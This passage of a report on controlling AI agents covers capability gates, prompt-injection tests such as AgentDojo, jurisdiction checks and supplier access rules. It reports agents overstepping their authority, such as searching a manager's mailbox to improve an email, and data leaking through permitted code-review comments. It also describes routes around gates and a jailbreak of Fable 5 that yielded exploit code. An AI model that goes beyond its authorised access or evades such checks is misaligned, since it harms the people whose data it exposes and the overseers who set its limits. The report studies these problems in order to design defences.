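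where $S_0$ is what the user granted. However long the chain gets, somebody who wants to know the furthest the data could go under these permissions has to read only the first grant. Millstone and colleagues apply the same principle to people. In their system, whoever is responsible for the data sets a ceiling, and the person building an agent can lower it but not raise it.

Most of DelegateGuard's test results follow from its design. Two small open models proposed the attacker's intended action in 42 and 44 of 45 trials, and the gate blocked every one, as any correct gate of this kind would. The results of a test with longer conversations were less predictable. The gate reduced the number of attacked tasks that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and the agents still finished all 45 tasks that involved no attack.

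All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a gate cannot prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends. If it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one containing a secret, because it cannot distinguish the two requests. A monitor that read the content stopped the leaks, but it also blocked four out of five legitimate messages.

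The initial grant of permissions also matters a great deal. When the researchers added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks got through because the gate correctly enforced a bad permission.

### When permitted steps add up

The most serious objection to checking each action is that each one can be within the agent's permission even when their combined effect is not. The retailer's agent is allowed to send the courier up to 500 addresses a day, so in a month it could send 15,000 without a single denial, although nobody at the retailer meant to hand over the customer list.

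Uchibeke accepts this objection and calls the pattern "structuring", the term for splitting up cash deposits to stay under a reporting threshold. The published algorithm compares each call with the passport's limits and keeps no running total. The sample passport includes a $25,000 daily cap, but the algorithm could not enforce it unless something else supplied the day's total. A draft of the next version adds totals over a moving period. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the field's two main gaps.

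Running totals solve the simplest cases, but they have to cover related agents and recipients. Two agents with a limit of 500 each can send 1,000 addresses to one courier, and one agent can send 500 to each of two couriers with the same owner. Information can add up too. In one of the trials by Millstone and colleagues, the gate had filtered the records an agent could see, but the number of rows left still revealed something about the protected data.

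*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a task authorises when nobody is attacking them. Its 648 tasks cover seven fields, including finance and security. Each can be done properly with some effort, but also offers a tempting, unauthorised shortcut. In one example, the user asks for a follow-up email, which requires only the contact record. A drifting agent also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

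Across 13 models, those that were better at the tasks generally drifted more. The models that completed over 90% of tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of its tasks. The drifting was mostly unnecessary, because for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without drifting.

These results only partly support the objection. Cao and colleagues describe drift as a failure of a whole sequence, but they count a run as drifting as soon as one action crosses the task's boundary. A gate given the exact boundary could block that action by itself. But somebody would have to write the boundary down for every task, and in this study it comes partly from unstated professional norms. An agent might well have a valid capability to search the company's mailboxes because other tasks require it. The gate would then allow the search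 of the manager's mailbox, even though this email did not call for it.

The study also looks at what drift might mean legally. A language model extracted 150 provisions from 11 legal instruments in the European Union, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. Another model matched 58 of them to at least one point where agents could drift. Of the drifting runs that touched any of these provisions, 93.5% touched provisions from at least two jurisdictions. The GDPR's data minimisation rule, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires, was the most commonly touched provision for every model.

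Cao and colleagues caution that this does not show that any law was violated or that several laws apply at once. The figure is probably high because these places have similar data protection rules. A comparable provision in Singapore's law does not make that law apply to the Dublin retailer's email. But the overlap suggests that one well-defined capability, limiting an agent to the data its task needs, would help a deployer comply in several places.

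### Rules that look at what came before

One reply to the objection is to give the gate rules that cover the history behind an action as well as the action itself. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. They now call it FORGE, but called it PCAS in earlier versions of the paper.

FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from one to another whenever the second might depend on the first. When the agent proposes an action, the gate follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have influenced it. In the paper's example, an agent reads a document from an outside vendor, then a sensitive file, and then tries to email somebody outside the company. Each step might be fine alone. The policy contains this rule:

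`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The gate must deny an action that sends something outside if untrusted material influenced the action and it carries sensitive data. For example, if an email draws on an untrusted document and a sensitive file, the graph passes both labels to the email, and the gate blocks it. The graph covers all the agents in a system, so the gate still blocks the email if two agents split the steps. Rules can also require approval before an action. In a system of agents researching drug safety, FORGE reduced unauthorised access to a government database from 40 instances in 15 trials to none.

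Better security can greatly reduce the useful work an agent completes. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, adding FORGE cut successful attacks on an agent running GPT-4o from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a blunter policy, which blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text, completion was only 33.2%. The effect depends on how well the rules fit the work. On simulated airline customer service, where the rules came from the airline's own policy, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gate gives the reason for each denial, and agents could often correct the mistake and continue.

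FORGE answers the objection well when the harm lies in a combination, such as a secret plus an outside recipient. It is less clear how much it helps when the harm lies in quantity. Nothing that led to the thirtieth transfer of 500 addresses is suspicious, and only a count would reveal the problem. Someone also has to think of each bad combination in advance. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that if the policy omits a condition, enforcement cannot recover the missing intent. The graph also covers only what the recording software captures, so once the courier has the addresses, the retailer's gate cannot track them to a subcontractor in Senegal.

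### Whether a permission counts abroad

A gate doesn't need a foreign government's agreement if the same company grants and checks the permission. The Dublin retailer's software can apply the retailer's own limits wherever the data goes. This changes when someone in another country has to rely on the permission. Suppose the agent tries to book €3,000 of cargo space with a freight company in Casablanca, which wants proof that the retailer authorised the booking.

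A digital signature can show that the holder of a particular key issued the credential and that nobody has altered it since. The freight company also needs to know that the key belongs to a real Irish company, that the issuer had the authority to bind that company, and that a court would hold the company to the booking. Those facts depend on company registers and law, which differ between countries.

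The same problem arises between organisations in a single country. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that no single identity provider can vouch for everything when an agent works across several organisations. An agent acting for a user in one organisation has to prove to another that the user authorised it. It could present a machine-verifiable credential as proof, but the other organisation must still decide which issuers it trusts, and it may not be able to read the credential. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), agent platforms and security products increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format.

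Governments are also developing separate schemes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents. It also suggests that Singapore could build on Corppass, which already recognises people authorised to act for a company.

China has gone further with a national system that links an agent to a verified person or company without revealing their identity to the businesses the agent deals with. He, Shan and colleagues, who helped build the system, planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026 (*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, 2026). For an individual, the Ministry of Public Security holds the identity and a second state body holds the link to the agent, so the authorities must obtain both to trace the person.

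He and colleagues acknowledge that such an identity is not automatically recognized in other countries. A Chinese agent's credential is no more valid under Europe's electronic identity rules than a Chinese identity card is as a travel document. Countries would need mutual recognition agreements or some independent mechanism, and He and colleagues say neither exists yet for agent identities.

Countries may have good reasons not to sign such agreements. Accepting another state's credentials means relying on its checks, and could also mean helping that state identify who is behind an agent. He and his colleagues argue that a country with strong courts must refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the requests meet the receiving country's standards of due process. They predict that the agent economy will split between countries with strong courts and countries without them.

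Without waiting for governments, the retailer and the freight company could agree in a contract that bookings carrying the retailer's signature are binding, but this is impractical for an agent that deals with hundreds of strangers. Even a credential that every country recognised would show only that the retailer had authorised the booking, and Moroccan law could still forbid the shipment.

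## The case for checking jurisdiction before each action

A capability gate would release the Casablanca cargo booking even if Moroccan law forbade the shipment, because it checks only what the retailer has permitted. Some designers therefore want legality to be a condition of release. Sato (2026) points out in *The Constitutional AI Protocol (CAP) for Agentic AI Systems* that a company's policy can permit market manipulation and a manager can approve a fraud.

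The case for checking first is strongest when nobody can undo an action's effects. Once the Moroccan courier has the 200 addresses, a regulator can fine the retailer and a court can award damages, but neither can restore the customers' privacy. A later penalty also depends on reaching somebody who can pay it. Some laws, such as Chapter V of the GDPR, set conditions that a retailer must meet before it acts, so checking afterwards is too late to prevent a violation.

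Agents also act quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that a machine might act so quickly and irrevocably that its user could not intervene in time. The paper proposes that the responsible person make the legal decision in advance and that software apply it to each action.

### How banks screen payments

Banks already check payments against sanctions lists before sending them, because they can rarely recover money sent to someone on a list. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, companies and governments. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list, and the European Union, Britain and the United Nations have their own.

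When the Dublin retailer pays the rug workshop, the bank's software compares the names in the payment message with the sanctions lists. The comparison has to be loose because an Arabic name can have many spellings in the Latin alphabet. If no name is close enough, the payment goes out. Otherwise the software holds it while a compliance officer checks further details, such as an address or date of birth. Most matches are false, and the officer releases the payment. If the match is real, the bank refuses the payment or freezes the money, depending on the sanctions, and reports it to the authorities.

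Sato calls this the closest existing analogy to the Constitutional AI Protocol. People turn a legal text into a list, software matches transactions against it, a person reviews the matches, and regulators can inspect the record. The protocol would extend the method to any agent action under any country's law.

Sanctions screening shows that a legal check before a payment is released can work at enormous scale, even where delay costs money, but the check can still fail. Under OFAC's "50 percent rule", sanctions also cover any company in which listed people together own at least half, even if the company itself is not listed. A bank that checks only the list will miss such a company and may be liable for the payment. Screening can also fail when payment messages leave out sanctioned names. The French bank BNP Paribas moved dollars through American banks for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba,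 and kept sanctioned names out of payment messages so that the screening would not catch them. In 2014 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion.

Sanctions checks are also unusually easy to automate, because governments publish the names of sanctioned parties and a confirmed match usually settles the question. Data transfers are harder to check, because nobody publishes a list of the purposes for which a retailer may send a customer's address abroad.

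### Turning legal readings into signed rules

Sato's protocol describes a gate that checks an agent's requests while the agent is running, however the agent was trained. It is unrelated to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training models.

The deployer first declares a primary jurisdiction, and any secondary ones, for each type of object the agent can act on, such as a booking. A "legal engineer", instructed by lawyers, then turns each relevant prohibition into a structured record. An auditor reviews the record and signs it, and the gate may not enforce a national rule without that signature. A record for the Dublin retailer might contain the following:

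| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class | Data protection |
| Jurisdiction | European Union |
| Legal authority | GDPR, Chapter V |
| Action pattern | Sending customer data outside the European Economic Area with no transfer safeguard on file |
| Review date | 30 June 2027 |
| Ambiguity flag | Clear |
| Declared by | The retailer |
| Verified by | An outside auditor |

When the agent requests an action, the gate first checks it against prohibitions that apply everywhere, such as those on child sexual abuse material and chemical weapons. It then checks the action against the records for the declared jurisdictions, and finally against any stricter ethical rules the deployer has adopted. Only an action that passes all three checks reaches the ordinary permission check, which uses Cedar, a policy language developed by Amazon Web Services.

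If a person has to approve an action, the gate also checks that decision before carrying out the action. Nobody can approve an action that is absolutely prohibited, but a manager can override a national rule by citing a legal basis such as a statute or court order. The gate records the citation but does not verify that it is correct.

The ambiguity flag is for rules whose scope is uncertain. The legal engineer marks a record "ambiguous" if it is unclear whether the law covers the pattern, and "disputed" if the question is in litigation or before a regulator. Any action that matches such a record goes to a person, with a note explaining the doubt. The person's decisions may later help the engineer narrow or widen the pattern.

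A flag applies to a rule, not to individual actions, so one doubtful rule can create a lot of work. Suppose the retailer relies on the GDPR's contract exception, and its lawyer cannot say when transfers stop being "occasional". If the lawyer flags that rule, someone has to review every matching transfer, including the first.

A companion draft, *Constitutional AI Protocol* (Sato, 2026), describes where the records come from. Each record identifies the law, article and version it implements, the authority that endorsed that reading of the law, and the basis for the reading, such as clear text or an official interpretation. A compiler then translates the record into Cedar. "Compliance with applicable law should be a package import," the draft begins, meaning that a developer would add the GDPR to a project much like a software library. This would require public authorities or other trusted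 bodies to endorse machine-readable readings of the law.

The protocol also covers changes in the law. The gate's software checks an official source for amendments at least once every 24 hours. If it finds one, it suspends the affected rule and holds the actions that the rule governs until the right authority endorses a new version. If the authority hasn't endorsed one within 30 days, the gate denies new actions unless a person overrides it.

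Actions the gate has already permitted may still finish, so a file that passes at noon could leave at midnight even if the law changes in between. Sato says a "safe harbor" protects the earlier permission, but a technical specification cannot protect the retailer from a regulator.

The protocol is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft is not a standard and implies no endorsement. The IETF's document tracker lists Sato's protocol as an individual submission that is not yet in any of the streams that lead to publication. Version 04, from June 2026, expires on 28 December unless a new version replaces it. The draft names Sovereign Object OS as its reference implementation but reports no tests.

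### Holding an action without effect

A second proposal, from Das (2026) in *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?*, separates where computing happens from who has authority over its effects. The Dublin retailer could keep using servers in Virginia, but nothing would leave them without an authorisation that the retailer controls from Dublin.

For the 200 addresses, the process would run like this:

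1. The agent prepares the file and names the courier. Das calls this proposal a "Candidate Act", and it has no outside effect yet.
2. A protected part of the system checks the act against the retailer's policy, including its purpose, destination and jurisdiction, and whether anyone has revoked the agent's authority.
3. If the checks succeed, the system issues an authorisation for this file, this courier and this release point. It can limit the authorisation to a single use.
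4. The release point, such as the server that sends data out of the cloud, checks the authorisation against the file that is actually about to leave.
5. The release point marks the authorisation as used and sends the file.

If the agent swaps the file or the courier after step 3, the authorisation no longer matches and nothing is sent. Marking the authorisation as used before sending prevents a crash or retry from causing a second transfer. The second check also deals with the noon-to-midnight problem, as long as the release point has up-to-date information.

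Das (2026), in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws*, applies the same mechanism to AI regulation. Each country's requirements become a machine-readable profile, so the same gate can use both a European profile and a South Korean one. The draft proposes this design only for high-stakes uses such as defence, power grids and satellites, because Das considers its cost and rigidity disproportionate for low-consequence uses. By that standard, disclosing a routine batch of delivery addresses might not require the gate, even though the disclosure is irreversible.

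Neither draft specifies which country's law applies or whether a particular transfer is lawful. Someone else has to answer both questions, and the mechanism makes the effect depend on those answers.

These are also individual Internet-Drafts. Both date from September 2026, are due to expire in March 2027, and list Das as an independent inventor. The draft on AI laws describes a reference implementation and its limitations, and does not claim that using the design amounts to legal compliance.

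### Contracts that carry the law in force

*Law at the Speed of AI* set out the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) in November 2026. AULA registers each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Contracts and other legal documents govern what the agent may do, and each document combines ordinary legal text with code for the parts that software can apply. A gate called the "legal interlock" checks every governed act against these documents.

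A document can include a "legal context clause", which brings in law from outside the contract. The clause lists the jurisdictions and kinds of activity in which the agent operates, and cites the relevant statutes, regulations and court decisions by their official identifiers. Which provisions apply to each act depends on the other party's jurisdiction, the class of data and the type of activity. If the retailer's agent sends addresses to Morocco and later pays an American supplier, the interlock should apply different provisions to each act.

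The interlock normally applies the version of the law in force at the time. Australia's federal register has an interface that lets software retrieve legislation as it stood on a given date, and the United States has one for federal regulations. Singapore's official site has no published interface. Most registers do not send machine-readable notices of amendments, so an interlock could keep applying an outdated rule for a while. Each verdict records the version or status of every provision applied, so a court could at least see which law the interlock used.

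How the interlock applies a provision depends on whether anyone has turned it into code. If nobody has, a "semantic evaluator" compares the agent's action with the legal text, or a person decides. People have been turning law into code since at least 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a logic program that represented much of the British Nationality Act. But most current government projects are pilots, and they concentrate on precise rules such as those for benefits and taxes.

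The interlock can allow an act, deny it, escalate it to a person or forward it to another system for a decision. In the paper's cross-border example, a company asks its bank to pay somebody at a second bank. The first bank's interlock checks the payment against the agent's limit, the client's instruction and the contract between the parties. If the payment is above the limit, the interlock contacts a central system before the payment is released. The second bank's agent runs its own interlock with the same version of the shared terms. These checks all concern authority and contract, but the example does not show the interlock applying either country's law.

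The paper lists empirical validation as an open question. It cites only tests of simpler systems, in particular one that Kereopa-Yorke and Praino built at Flinders University to control how models answer questions for Australian public servants. Their software required citations and approved sources, and sent high-risk questions to a person or declined them. It improved all four models they tested, across about 12,600 scored responses. They moved it from South Australia to Victoria by changing a configuration file, which suggests that developers can keep local rules outside the model and swap them. However, the two states share a federal legal system, and the software checked single answers, not actions by agents.

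### One rule for both checks

The capability and jurisdiction checks can be combined into one rule. Let $C$ be the capabilities an agent holds and $J(a)$ the set of jurisdictions whose law applies to the effects of an action $a$. The gate should release the action only if

$$\big(\exists\, c \in C : c \text{ covers } a\big)\ \wedge\ \big(\forall\, j \in J(a) : j \text{ allows } a\big).$$

At least one capability must cover the action, and every applicable jurisdiction must allow it. A single jurisdiction's prohibition is therefore enough to stop an action that a capability covers.

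The rule assumes that the gate can determine $J(a)$. If it cannot, or if it cannot determine whether one of the applicable laws allows the action, it should hold the action and escalate it to a person. An action without a capability fails regardless of the law, so the gate can deny it without escalating.

If the gate is given no jurisdictions, a naive check that all of them allow the action will pass, because a statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true. The gate has to treat an empty set as unknown.

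Suppose that the retailer's agent may send names and addresses to couriers on the approved list, and that the Moroccan courier is on it. The retailer and the courier have signed the standard contract clauses, and lawyers have assessed Moroccan law and found nothing in American or Moroccan law that forbids the transfer. The two checks can then combine in four ways:

| Proposed transfer | Does a capability cover it? | Does every applicable law allow it? | Decision |
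|---|---|---|---|
| 200 addresses to the Moroccan courier | Yes | Yes | Release |
| The same file, after a regulator has ordered the retailer to suspend transfers to Morocco | Yes | No | Deny |
| The same file to a courier in Oslo who is not on the approved list | No | Yes | Deny |
| The same file to a marketing company outside Europe that has offered to buy it | No | No | Deny |

The three denials call for different responses. A manager can fix the Oslo transfer by adding the courier to the list, but the suspended transfer can't go ahead until the retailer satisfies the regulator. Adding the marketing company to the list would solve only half of the problem, so the gate should record both reasons for that denial. Otherwise somebody may grant the missing permission and believe the sale is now allowed.

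Now suppose the Moroccan courier writes that a subcontractor will print the labels but doesn't say where. The capability still covers sending the file to the courier, but the retailer no longer knows where the addresses will end up. The gate should hold the file until a person finds out. That person should also get legal advice if necessary.

### Declared countries and actual effects

In Sato's design, the deployer declares the jurisdictions in advance, but a particular action may have effects elsewhere. The Boston rug company that sells only to Americans would naturally declare the United States. If its agent then starts emailing offers to people in Lyon, that declaration, though accurate when made, becomes incomplete, and the gate will check the emails only against American rules.

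The protocol makes this mistake hard to notice because the gate permits an action when no prohibition matches. A country whose law nobody has encoded therefore looks the same as a country that allows everything. A missing signature also removes a restriction, because the gate must not enforce an unsigned national prohibition. The permission check that follows may still stop the action, but it covers only what the deployer has allowed. The Open Agent Passport, by contrast, denies any request for which it has no policy.

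Even the declaration's format is too coarse for some laws. Each record takes a two-letter country code, which cannot distinguish California from the rest of the United States. Yet Sato gives California's privacy act as an example of a law that a record could implement.

If a deployer declared every country as a precaution, somebody would have to write, sign and update rules for all of them, and a strict rule from a country with no connection to the action might block it. How a gate should handle conflicts between two countries' rules is a separate problem.

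AULA comes closer to what the combined rule requires because it selects provisions using facts about each act, but it can select only from the jurisdictions in the legal context clause. If the retailer's clause covers Ireland, France, the United States and Morocco, AULA will not apply Senegalese law when the courier passes the addresses to a subcontractor in Senegal. Das lets the release point determine an act's destination instead of relying on the agent's report. This helps against false reports, though a server's address may be a poor guide to where a person or company is.

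### When the signed rule is wrong

A gate can also apply the right country's law but get it wrong. The designers reply that the gate never interprets the law. Sato says that courts, regulators and lawyers decide what a law means, and the gate applies their decisions once a qualified person has encoded them. Das also leaves legal determinations to others.

This is a good answer to the complaint that software is posing as a court. It also makes identifiable people responsible, since each record shows who declared it and who signed it. But it does not make the reading correct, and a gate will repeat one person's mistake in every action that matches the rule.

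Sato's own draft contains mistakes of this kind. A table described as binding for European deployments matches the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act to the protocol's rules. It lists Article 5(1)(c) as banning social scoring by public authorities and Article 5(1)(d) as covering live biometric identification in public spaces. These descriptions match the European Commission's 2021 proposal. In the Act as passed, the ban on social scoring also covers private companies, Article 5(1)(d) covers predicting crimes from profiling alone, and live biometric identification is in Article 5(1)(h). A gate that followed the table could let a private company run a social scoring scheme that the Act forbids.

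The draft's worked example also misdescribes the law. In it, a Japanese travel company's agent asks to share a guest's location with a logistics firm, and the gate denies the request because of the GDPR. The company then consults lawyers and obtains an "adequacy decision". The European Commission does not make these decisions for a single company's transfer, so the company would ordinarily have used contract clauses. An auditor should catch errors like these before signing, but they were still in the fifth version, which shows how easy they are to miss.

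Deciding whether an action matches a rule can also require interpretation. A signed rule might stop health data from leaving Europe without the customer's explicit consent. Suppose a customer then types into the delivery instructions, "Please ring twice, I'm on dialysis." If the retailer's database labels that field as delivery notes, the rule will not match. Whoever chose the label has in effect decided that the note is not health data, probably without thinking about the law. Sato acknowledges a similar problem with the protocol's ban on manipulation. Whether an agent is exploiting someone depends on its purpose and on who benefits. The gate cannot check these mechanically, so a separate classifier may be needed.

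AULA goes further than the designers' reply allows, since its semantic evaluator compares acts with legal text that nobody has coded. *Law at the Speed of AI* limits the danger by specifying that a machine-learning component can never turn a denial into permission. This protects against an evaluator that is too lenient about a coded rule, but less so when no coded rule forbids the act and the evaluator wrongly finds no conflict.

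The paper also relies on layers of safeguards. If each layer independently misses one unlawful act in ten, three layers together miss only one in a thousand:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001.$$

The paper notes that failures with a shared cause weaken this effect, and a misread law is an obvious example. If the retailer's lawyer wrongly believes that a transfer needs no safeguard, the coded rule, the reviewer's instructions and the contract may all contain the same mistake.

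### Delay, failure and other routes

Most of the work of a legal check can be done in advance, which limits the delay from checking before every action. Das divides the work into a "cold path" and a "hot path". The cold path runs ahead of time and includes fetching policies, verifying certificates and registering release points. Just before release, the hot path only compares a few facts about the action with information already stored nearby. The lawyers' assessment of Moroccan law also belongs on the cold path, so the gate only has to confirm that the courier, the data and the contract match.

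Das would also check each file once rather than checking every packet of data, as long as nobody can redirect or enlarge the transfer afterwards. For very large files, the release point can verify a stored digital fingerprint instead of reading the whole file again.

People are much slower. If a legal question takes two days to answer, 200 customers wait two more days for their rugs. A deployer under that pressure may start approving escalations without reading them. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that high volumes of review wear people down until they approve by reflex. When there are too many escalations, its design narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. The paper acknowledges that the system does not control the quality of each person's judgement.

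Failing closed is a sensible default for an irreversible disclosure, but doing nothing can also break the law. Under the GDPR, a company that discovers a personal data breach must usually notify the regulator within 72 hours. If the retailer's agent prepares the notice and the gate holds it because a rule is under suspension, the retailer could miss the deadline. Sato's national records contain only prohibitions and have no category for legal obligations. A deployer would need a separate process for obligations, with a person on call and a deadline for each decision.

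Checking each action doesn't protect the data if it can leave by an unchecked route. Das insists that every route to a protected effect, including file exports, storage replication and secondary gateways, must end at the same release point or an equivalent one. The retailer might have a perfect gate on its "send file" function while a nightly backup copies the same customer database to another country. Finding these routes is ordinary security work, and it has to be repeated whenever somebody connects a new tool.

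The gate must also be out of the agent's reach. Sato describes three levels of protection, in which the gate runs as a library inside the application, as a separate process or inside protected hardware. In the draft, Sato says an agent cannot bypass the gate at any level, but also calls the protection at the lowest level "probabilistic". A retailer that needs a firm guarantee should therefore run the gate as a separate process or inside protected hardware.

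A deployer can also choose not to install a gate. AULA would address this by having banks, suppliers and other businesses refuse unregistered agents. That could work for payments and bookings, where the agent needs the other side's cooperation, but it would do little to stop an agent from sending personal data to a willing recipient.

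## The case for controlling where the system runs and who may use it

A deployer can refuse to install a gate, but it still has to run its agent somewhere. Most deployers rent servers from a cloud company and buy access to a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Those suppliers usually know which region handles the work and who pays for it. Some governments and companies would therefore control where the system runs and who may use it, without controlling its individual actions.

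A server's location and a customer's identity are easier to check than the place where an action takes effect. A data centre doesn't move, and an inspector can visit it. A business customer has a registered name and a bank account. Neither check requires predicting what the agent will do, so a supplier can do both once, when the customer signs up, instead of before every tool call. Controls on location also fit the limits on enforcement, since the Irish authorities can act against a data centre in Dublin but can't close a courier's office in Morocco.

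There are also few suppliers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to govern AI during inference, when a trained model is running and producing output. One starting point is a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, when selling computing power for developing advanced AI. Ansari thinks the same companies could do this for inference. It would be harder, because inference customers send huge numbers of small automated requests instead of booking a few long jobs.

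### Laws that keep data in the country

Data-localisation laws require companies to keep certain data on servers inside a country. Since 2015, Russia has required companies that collect its citizens' personal data to store it in databases in Russia, and in 2016 it blocked LinkedIn for not doing so. In 2018, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their payment data only in India. It later barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for almost a year after finding that the company had not complied. China has a similar rule for critical infrastructure operators and companies that handle large amounts of personal information. The GDPR lets exporters send data abroad if they meet the conditions of Chapter V, so it does not require local storage.

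These laws matter for AI agents even when an agent sends nothing to anyone, because a model has to receive a record to read it. If the Dublin retailer's agent looks up an order and the model runs in Virginia, the order record goes to Virginia.

India's central bank lets payment companies process data abroad, but they must delete the data there and bring it back within a day. A company that sends data to a model provider abroad could break this rule, because providers often keep records for longer. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to monitor abuse, although some customers can opt out.

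### Regional hosting and country lists

A company can obey a localisation law only if its suppliers let it choose where the model runs. Ansari calls this "jurisdiction-bounded inference" and describes what four large suppliers offered in May 2026:

| Supplier | Controls over place or customer |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Access to models region by region, with private network connections |
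| Anthropic | A setting that keeps inference in the United States or allows it anywhere; regional hosting through cloud companies |
| Google | Regional quotas, documented commitments on where data stays, a network perimeter, and encryption keys that the customer manages |
| OpenAI | A list of supported countries; a choice of region for eligible accounts; regional hosting through Amazon and Microsoft |

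Ansari considers Google's controls the most extensive. Anthropic's own setting had no European option, so the Dublin retailer would have had to buy Claude through a cloud company to keep the processing in the EU. A deployer also has to check how its supplier routes requests, since Amazon, for example, offers profiles that spread one customer's requests across several regions.

Supported-country lists restrict who may use a system, not where it runs. A supplier refuses to serve people in countries not on its list, and typically infers their location from an internet address, a phone number or a payment card. A traveller or anyone with a virtual private network can appear to be somewhere else. A company's location also reveals little about who owns it. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported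 regions such as China.

### How well these controls hold up

Ansari rates jurisdiction-bounded inference "currently deployable", the highest of four ratings. The rating means only that at least one major supplier already runs the underlying technology commercially. Ansari separately tests whether it would stop someone determined to get around it, using twelve kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of ability with four roles: the model's developer, the deployer, the end user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it.

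Jurisdiction-bounded inference applies to six of the twelve combinations. Ansari rates the control adequate against two of them, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two. None of the twenty mechanisms in the review is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Ansari finds that the mechanisms generally work when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium ability. They should therefore work for a retailer that wants to keep its data in Europe, but they would not reliably stop a government agency that wants to hide where it runs a model.

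Suppliers' logs show which region accepted a request and where the supplier routed it, but they don't prove which machine did the computing. An outsider has to take the supplier's word for that.

Trusted execution environments could help. These are sealed parts of a computer that can produce a signed statement of what code they are running. Ansari expects suppliers to need two or three years to build them into their model services, because the hardware exists but none of the four suppliers offers it through the interface customers use to call a model. Even once they do, a signed statement about the code would not by itself prove where the machine is.

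A deployer can also avoid suppliers by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights. Ansari's ratings are based on evidence from commercial services and don't cover models that people run on their own computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

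### Restricting models because of their technical ability

Rules about hosting and supported countries mostly treat weak and strong models alike. A government may instead restrict only models with technical abilities that worry it, such as breaking into computer systems. This approach is attractive because it doesn't restrict the retailer's dispatch assistant.

The United States tried restricting access to AI models by nationality in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners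 inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 statute as its likely basis. The statute lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

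The order weakened the claim that identity is easy to check. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off everyone, including Americans. A supplier may know that a customer pays from Boston without knowing the nationality of the employee using the account. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Suppliers could ask for passports, as banks do, but one company account may serve thousands of employees and the agents that work for them.

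Technical ability is hard to assess as well. The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the finding, but if its tests are right, the order denied foreigners something they could easily get from another model.

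The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to some American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

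An executive order of 2 June said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. The government also drew up a "voluntary framework" for such releases but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A foreign deployer that builds its agent on a leading American model therefore has little way of knowing whether it might lose access.

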